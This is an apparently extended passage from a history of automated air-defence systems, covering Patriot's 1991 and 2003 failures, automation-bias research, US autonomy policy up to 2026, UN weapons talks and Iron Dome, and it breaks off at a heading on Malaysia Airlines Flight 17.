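In 1990 the Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The researchers worked on better displays and better training. The main account of the programme is *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), edited by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas.

Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues at a Navy laboratory in San Diego built a display that addressed what had gone wrong on the *Vincennes*. It plotted each aircraft's height and range over time, so officers could see a climb without comparing numbers from memory. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what an aircraft was. Eight pairs of experienced officers, acting as a ship's captain and tactical officer, worked through four simulated confrontations, two with the display and two without. With it, they took more of the defensive steps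 the situation called for and asked fewer questions to clarify what was happening.

*Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, describes an experiment in which five-person teams of naval officers ran simulated air defence problems before and after training. Some teams learned to spot signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Other teams learned the same skills, and their leaders also gave regular short summaries of the situation. A control group had neither kind of training. The trained teams improved more than the control group, and their members volunteered more information. In related work, Marvin Cohen and colleagues taught officers to look for evidence against their first impression and to imagine how it could be wrong. The trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence.

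These results suggest that mistakes like those of the *Vincennes* crew are partly preventable. The groups were small, though, and simulations cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack. The experiments show that displays and training can improve a crew's performance, but because they compared crews only with other crews, they do not show whether the improved crew and the computer together do better than the computer alone.

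### Patriot against Scuds

In January 1991 Iraq began firing modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews turned on the automatic mode. The 1984 guidance against using this mode concerned aircraft, and crews had far less time to respond to a Scud.

The short-range ballistic missile in the earlier table left about 40 seconds between detection and the last useful launch. At 2 km per second instead of 1.5, it would leave about 28 seconds, and two arriving together would leave an operator less than 14 seconds for each. The computer also needs part of that time to confirm the track. Crews could switch on the automatic mode when warned of an incoming Scud, but they could not sensibly approve each launch.

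Hawley heard several anecdotal reports of wartime near misses in which Patriot, in automatic mode, had misclassified friendly aircraft. None ended in a shootdown.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

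Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. This lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the clock was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

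To follow a target, the computer predicted where it would be next and examined only that stretch of the radar's range. The prediction depended on the time between two measurements. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion in only some parts of the software, so the errors in the two times did not cancel out. After 100 hours of operation, the search area was 687 metres out of place. The radar detected the Scud, but the computer found nothing in the search area and discarded the detection as false.

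An operator at the console could not have corrected this in either mode, because the computer presented no target to approve. People elsewhere had a better chance to correct it. Israeli data had revealed the drift two weeks earlier, and on 21 February the Army's Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took about a minute and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

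### How many Scuds Patriot destroyed

On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. By April 1992 the Army had lowered its estimate of Patriot's success rate to about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths.

In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true rate could be higher, because some warheads may have been destroyed without leaving strong evidence. George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT studied television recordings of the engagements and found almost no sign that Patriot had destroyed any warheads. Patriot's defenders answered that the cameras could have missed hits, because they took only about 30 pictures a second. If the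 two missiles close at 3 km per second, they move 100 metres closer together between pictures. But the recordings also showed Scuds continuing past the explosions and blowing up on the ground. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), a review by the physicist Jeremiah Sullivan and colleagues, found that none of the objections overturned Lewis and Postol's main result.

The evidence favours the critics, although nobody can give an exact figure. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and many broke up on the way down, so Patriot had to hit a tumbling warhead among debris. Returning control to an operator would not have solved that problem. The war showed that automatic mode could launch in time, but not that the launches protected much.

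### Hawley's warning

The Army drew a more favourable conclusion about Patriot. Hawley recalls that it came home "very full of itself", and that this self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. That trust looks even less justified given the dispute over Patriot's record against Scuds, because it rested on a success rate that the Army itself was lowering.

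In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command systems at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. He had read the research on people and automation and decided that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious, but failed to persuade them. He set out his argument in a paper that remained unpublished until 2005.

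In the published version, Hawley and colleagues consider automation unavoidable given the speed of modern threats, but they worry about its effect on the operator. Someone who watches a process instead of running it tends to lose track of the situation and gradually loses the skill to take over. They borrow Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of the job at once, and trading it, where one hands the job to the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic is trading control, so the crew has to know when to hand the engagement over and when to take it back. That requires different training and displays from the old job.

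After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The published text came out after those losses, so outside readers cannot tell how much of it was in the original draft. Whatever the draft contained, Hawley reports that in the years after the 1991 war the Army gave Patriot's operators less training and put less experienced people in its crews.

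## 2003: Patriot shoots down two allied aircraft

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they had up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four other countries in the region to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the units had no general role against aircraft but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Within two weeks, American batteries had shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

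In both cases the computer reported an enemy missile, and people had some chance to disagree before anything fired.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

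The best account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. The board had the flight data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had written them to cover weapons from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

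The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. In an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy points out that this left the crew with only one way to identify the aircraft, which failed.

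If the crew had waited, the classification would probably have changed with the Tornado's flight path. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but had not practised recognising false alarms.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The RAF board gives about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board's figure is the best supported, and a minute was enough time to hold fire and watch the track.

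The American and British governments explained the loss differently. US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), the minister who reported to the British Parliament, said no single cause was to blame and listed Patriot's broad criteria and its rules of engagement as well as the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders fail often enough that a silent one is weak evidence of an enemy, and the rules allowed the crew to fire on little more than a silent transponder and a flight path.

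### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which put a person back in the loop. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary of its inquiry, one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the track too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident. But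 the batteries used the same type of radar and similar software, so whatever had misled one could easily mislead the other.

The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher would fire at once. Two interceptors launched. White reported seeing them over the radio and tried to turn away, but they destroyed his aircraft within seconds.

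The sources disagree about what the command post ordered. The Washington Post reports that it ordered a launch. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reprinted news story, quotes the summary as saying that it ordered the battery to "launch status" and broke procedure by doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account better.

They also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked on to the F/A-18 nearby. If so, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the track that the crew checked was not his. The disagreement may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs (2004) in *Blue On Blue*, none of the battalion's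 data recorders was working.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Crews that held their fire

Riggs, a television reporter from Dallas, had travelled with the battalion that shot White down. His sources there described two occasions when crews did better than the computer.

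White's flight leader was still in the air when his aircraft also appeared as a missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but because they were further from the supposed missile, they had time to check the flight data first, and they did not fire. To check, an operator only had to press a tab on the display, which showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

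The next day Echo Battery, which had fired at White, saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the display and held their fire. The soldiers later believed the tracks had been friendly aircraft.

These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, but if they are right, they are unusually good evidence that operators can improve the result. The crews who held fire had the same equipment and much the same training as those who fired. In automatic mode with ready launchers, the computer would have fired. Alpha's officers had more time, and Echo's had just learned from a tragedy to doubt the screen.

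The Army had reason to doubt it much earlier. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a crew prepare to engage a missile until an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these, crews with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation. Hawley found that operational tests had also revealed the classification errors, but that the operators' training never covered them.

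### Eleven engagements or twelve

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | 11 engagements, 2 of friendly aircraft | Engagements by US Patriot units |
| Defense Science Board | 9 enemy missiles engaged, 3 fratricide incidents | Includes an attack by an American aircraft on a Patriot battery |
| CBS News | 12 engagements, 3 involving friendly aircraft | Apparently the same 9 missiles and 3 incidents |
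| NBC News Clone | At least 10 of 17 missiles aimed at Kuwait shot down, 22 Patriots fired | Official figures, which count interceptors and not engagements |

In the third incident, which happened between the two shootdowns, an F-16 pilot detected a radar tracking his aircraft and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot had done the right thing. Patriot did not fire in this incident, so Hawley's total of eleven is the better count of its engagements. The number of interceptors is higher because a battery may fire more than one at a target, as Echo did at White. The difference between nine and ten Iraqi missiles remains unexplained.

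Of the eleven targets that US Patriot units engaged, two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The error rate differed by type of target. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, but the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. That was far better than Patriot's record in 1991, although the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were fairly slow and did not break up in flight.

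### Four thousand flights for every missile

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. That is about 4,600 flights per missile, which the Defense Science Board rounded to "4,000-to-1".

Suppose that the computer recognises all nine missiles and also reports a fraction *e* of the friendly flights as missiles. The chance that any one missile warning is real is then

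9/(9 + 41,000*e*).

| Friendly flights reported as missiles | False warnings | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 96% |

A computer that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in about four out of five of its missile warnings. In the real war there were more chances for error, because several batteries could observe the same flight. If each of about 60 units had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would be less than one per million observations.

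Under the firing rule from the start of this history, a crew should fire when such a warning has an 18% chance of being real only if letting a missile through is more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friend. A chemical warhead heading for a base with thousands of soldiers easily meets that condition, but an anti-radiation missile aimed at one radar might not. The Army could reasonably have set a lower threshold for ballistic missiles than for anti-radiation missiles, and told crews to wait longer before firing at the latter.

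An operator can reduce the losses by rejecting false warnings. Let *a* be the chance that an operator lets the shot go ahead when the warning is false. The expected number of friendly aircraft engaged is then 41,000*ea*. If the operator approves everything, *a* is 1 and the result is the same as with no operator. This is what Hawley means when he says that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice.

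Patriot crews did not approve every engagement in 2003. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and only two shootdowns followed. But CBS News found that the computers usually corrected such errors themselves, so the number of aircraft the operators saved is unknown.

### Why the operators trusted the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed soldiers and watched crews train. They blamed the shootdowns on designers who had automated tasks with too little regard for the effect on operators, and on an Army that had too much faith in the technology and did not deal with its known errors. Rote training and inexperienced crews made this worse, and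 operators ended up trusting the computer too much and monitoring it poorly. In 2017 Hawley also stressed that operators who have only been watching are slow to take back control.

Mackworth's wartime experiments had already shown how attention fades during a long watch. Later research examined how well people monitor a machine that is usually right. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine. The volunteers had to catch any faults that the system missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do but monitor the engine, they caught nearly all of them. People seem to stop checking a consistent machine when they have other work, which is a sensible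 use of attention while the machine works but makes them more likely to miss its failures.

Re-entry is the problem of taking over a task after only watching it. Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, in which an operator has to notice what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with different amounts of computer help. When the computer failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked by hand. The tactical director's mistake was of this kind, because to predict what his order would do, he needed to know what mode the batteries were in as well as what was in the sky.

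The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" in training and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, quotes a Patriot platoon leader who found the simulated battles unrealistic and said so much happened at once that crews learned only to react. The Army also moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

The evidence supports some parts of this diagnosis better than others. Both crews saw the warning on the screen promptly and acted too fast, so loss of vigilance explains little about the two shootdowns. Excessive trust explains more, as do missing information and a confusing arrangement of switches. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. He traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

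### Bainbridge on what automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the year before Patriot entered service. Her examples were mostly industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable. They start with the parts they understand well enough to program. The person is left with the parts they could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The remaining work is therefore the hardest part of the original job.

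Automation also makes a person worse at that work. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has not been running the process does not know its recent history. But a failure is likely to be unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than before. A person monitoring the computer also has no good way to check its decisions in real time if the designers installed it because it decides better and faster than people do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

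Patriot fits this argument closely. The computer handled clear cases, and operators had to catch the tracks it misclassified. Hawley found that the designers had never properly worked out what tasks were left to operators or whether people could do them. Testers then assumed, without checking, that operators would make up for the classification errors. After 1991 the Army cut training, the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended.

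Her argument does not justify removing the operator, though it is sometimes read that way. If the computer cannot tell a Tornado from a missile, removing the crew leaves nobody to make that distinction. But Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be.

### What changed afterwards

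The Air Force already had operational control of the Patriot units. After White's death, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Air Force controllers had a wider view of the sky than a crew in a van, so this rule could well have saved the Tornado had it been in force earlier. It was close to useless against ballistic missiles, because there was often too little time to ask. Hawley says that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came within Patriot's reach during the war, so the effect of the delay was never tested. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

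The commander of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share their tracks well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. These supporting changes were essential, because the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently had control already. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report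 that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This probably refers to the Tornado, since Hawley says Patriot was in automatic mode when it engaged the F/A-18.

Army instructors added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs too soon. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

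### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare Patriot with Aegis to show how organisations shape people's trust in automation. Both systems have manual, semi-automatic and automatic settings.

The Army and Navy used these options differently. By 2002 the Army had reversed its 1984 guidance and made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Patriot crews learned to trust the system "without question". The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

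This is good evidence that organisation matters, but not that it matters more than technology. The equipment differed, since Aegis gave its crews much finer control over automatic fire. Aegis also had a room full of people and a ship's communications, while two soldiers ran the engagement in a Patriot control van. The comparison is based on a few accidents in different wars and does not count how many friendly aircraft each system had tracked without harm.

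The Navy's preference for human judgement did not always make its crews cautious. The same 1991 manual told them to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct IFF reply and time was short, so a hurried Navy crew might have fired at the Tornado too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct information from the computer, but they go too far in saying that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. It had only recorded data from which the crew might have worked that out.

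The Army later added a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion's command post so that a larger team would make the decision to fire. It modelled the centre on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. In a 2006 test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". But the Army had not trained the crews properly for the new arrangement, so the test could not show whether the Navy's approach would have made Patriot safer.

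## After 2003: written rules for human control and surveys of its practice

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Phalanx and Patriot had been able to do this for about thirty years, so the policy had to cover equipment the services already relied on as well as weapons not yet built. The Directive eased the rules for defences of this kind. Requiring a person to approve every shot would have forced the Navy to give up Phalanx's automatic mode.

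### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can operate in either mode counts as autonomous, so Patriot does too, even when its crew approves each launch.

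Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although people often assume that a human has to approve each attack. The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people also exercise judgment when they decide where and when to use a weapon. A captain exercises this kind of judgment when switching Phalanx to automatic in the open sea.

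Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who will decide. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but the duties that go with it are more definite. The services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its displays must clearly show what the operator has to do and what the system will do. If Patriot had met that last requirement in 2003, the tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready might have known that they would fire at once.

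Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A defensive weapon can skip this review if it meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It selects and engages "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence for an installation with people in it, or for a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.
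- Its purpose is to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks.

The exemption in the 2012 version covered only weapons at the place they were defending. The 2023 revision extended it to defence over a network, where the weapon can be somewhere else, and added a similar exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for testing, displays and training.

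The conditions describe Phalanx almost exactly. Patriot fits them when it guards an air base, but a battery guarding a city is harder to describe as local defence of an installation. The exemption also depends on how the services intend to use a weapon, so it does not protect against a weapon that misidentifies what its radar detects. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were defending their own battery against a missile seconds away, which is the situation the exemption was written for.

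### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions.

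The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. As of December 2026, the January 2023 text is the last version known to have been in force, though a newer one may have replaced it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 covers notification of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

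Written rules also need staff to carry them out. The Directive requires developers of AI weapons to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February.

### The talks at the United Nations

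Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states want a treaty that requires such control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. Scharre (2023), who helped to draft the directive's 2012 text, calls this phrase a centrepiece of the US position.

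"Control" suggests that a person can affect each attack, whereas a commander can exercise "judgment" hours beforehand, for example by writing an Aegis doctrine statement.

Austria, Brazil and Mexico are among the states that have pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed that states ban those that target people or behave unpredictably. The proposal would allow others but limit their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the presence of civilians. It would also require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. A Phalanx on a warship far from shore could meet those limits, but meeting them would be much harder with a Patriot battery beside a busy air route.

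The United States, Russia, India and Israel have argued that the existing law of war is enough. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would not cover an air defence system with an abort button.

States decide by consensus under the convention, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most want. Supporters therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for further consultations. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

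The Geneva group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026, and its last scheduled session before the conference ran from 31 August to 4 September. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In September *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) described the rules as "contested and incomplete". A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, so no treaty from these talks could be in force in December 2026, whatever the November conference decided.

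### Who owns automatic air defences

A ban on every weapon that can select its own targets would cover equipment that many of the negotiating states already own. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that at least 89 countries, nearly half the members of the UN, had air defences with automatic functions. They used public sources to build a dataset of 381 military systems with some autonomous functions, then identified which countries had the air defences in it.

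The count covers what governments own. It does not show how many of them ever switch on an automatic mode, or under what orders.

In 2021, Bode and Watts tried to examine practice more closely by cataloguing air defence systems. They describe the catalogue's scope as 28 systems in at least sixty states, but its contents list has 27 entries and does not include Iron Dome. For each system, they used public sources to record the history, range, targets, upgrades, automatic functions and reaction time, and marked the gaps "No Data Available".

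The entry for the French Crotale NG missile shows the limits of this method. It classifies the operator as on the loop, with only a short time to veto. But the description it quotes covers automation from detection to tracking, and the only override it mentions is of the computer's choice of sensor, so it doesn't establish who authorises the missile launch. The reported reaction time of six seconds is better evidence that the operator has little time to think.

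The catalogue also records upgrades that gave operators more information or manual control. Finland's Crotales received a better thermal camera because radar can detect an object but often can't identify it. According to a sales manager at Thales, which makes the system, the camera lets an operator tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. The Dutch navy's modernised Goalkeeper gun can calculate its aim and change targets faster, and its new display also lets an operator track and engage fast boats by hand. The overall trend is towards supervision, since computers have taken over most of the fast work, but the operator's role has not steadily shrunk in every respect.

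### Two views of what counts as control

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in two senses. The operator often cannot deliberate, because the system works too fast and its task is too complex. Each new automatic function has also left the operator a little less to decide, until people hold "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They think armed forces have come to accept this as normal without openly choosing it, and that the habit will weaken any treaty that requires meaningful control.

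One proposal sets three conditions for human control at the moment of firing. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation outside, and be able to question the computer's choice rather than simply trust it. An operator who can press the abort button but fails to meet any one of these conditions has only nominal control.

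The opposing view, which underlies the US exemption, is that people exercise most of their control through the limits they set beforehand. A Phalanx has a short range and tests the speed and direction of its targets. If it is on only for the twenty minutes when the captain expects an attack, it can do little that the captain did not foresee. The abort button lets people stop some of the actions that the captain did not foresee.

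An abort button helps only if somebody notices a mistake while the missile is in the air. An interceptor that averages 1 km per second reaches a target 12 km away in 12 seconds. An operator who has just judged the target hostile is unlikely to learn anything in that time to change the judgement, so the limits have to prevent most of the mistakes.

How well limits work depends on what else is in the sky. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he authorised his men to fire at the wrong location and two American soldiers were wounded. He argues that people must keep the decision to kill in ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, because the sky is "low-clutter, structured, and predictable".

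Bode and Watts support their thesis with four studies of air defence systems that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, in incidents including Iran Air 655 and the Patriot losses. Studying only failures can show how control fails, but not how often it works. Rocket defences are a useful contrast because their crews use them often.

### Rockets and mortar shells

Israel put Iron Dome into service in 2011, mainly to stop rockets from Gaza. A siren gives people in the border town of Sderot about 15 seconds to reach shelter, and people in Tel Aviv about 90. Radar picks up a rocket soon after launch, and a computer works out where it will land. If the rocket's engine has burned out at height *h*, and it is climbing at speed *w* and moving horizontally at speed *s*, then without air resistance it lands after

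*t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*))/*g*

seconds, at a horizontal distance *st*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 2 km up that is climbing at 200 metres per second and moving sideways at 300 will land about 49 seconds later, nearly 15 km away. A real system has to allow for air resistance, and it improves the estimate with each radar measurement.

Iron Dome lets a rocket fall if its predicted impact point is in open ground. If the point is in a defended area, the computer plans an interception. The Israeli military published these figures for eight days of fighting in November 2012.

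| Outcome | Rockets |
|---|---|
| Fell in open areas | 875 |
| Failed at launch | 152 |
| Intercepted by Iron Dome | 421 |
| Hit built-up areas | 58 |
| Total | 1,506 |

Only about a third of the rockets threatened a built-up area, and on these figures Iron Dome stopped 88% of that third. Theodore Postol, who had also disputed Patriot's 1991 record, argued that many interceptions left the warhead intact. This dispute is about the interceptor and has little to do with the operators.

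People make the value judgment beforehand, when they decide which areas to defend. During an attack, crews watch the display and can block a launch. Public accounts differ on whether crews normally approve each interception or only supervise. The difference matters less here than for Patriot, because airliners do not fly along a rocket's path and an operator could add little to the computer's prediction.

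False alarms also do fairly little harm. In March 2018 Iron Dome launched about twenty interceptors at what turned out to be machine-gun fire from Gaza. At a commonly quoted price of around $50,000 each, this wasted about $1 million but hurt nobody. In the firing rule, *F* is small and *L* is a rocket landing on a town, so the defenders should fire on weak evidence. Their limits are imperfect, though, and during the fighting of May 2021 Iron Dome shot down one of Israel's own small drones.

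The US Army had a similar problem at its bases in Iraq, and in 2005 it began to mount Phalanx guns on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. A mortar shell that leaves the tube at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 60 degrees, lands 3.5 km away after about 35 seconds, so a crew had very little time. The gun needed more precautions on land than at sea because there were more people it could hit by mistake. Bases had helicopters overhead and often a town nearby, so the Army switched to rounds that explode in the air if they miss, and crews had to keep friendly aircraft out of the line of fire.

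### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

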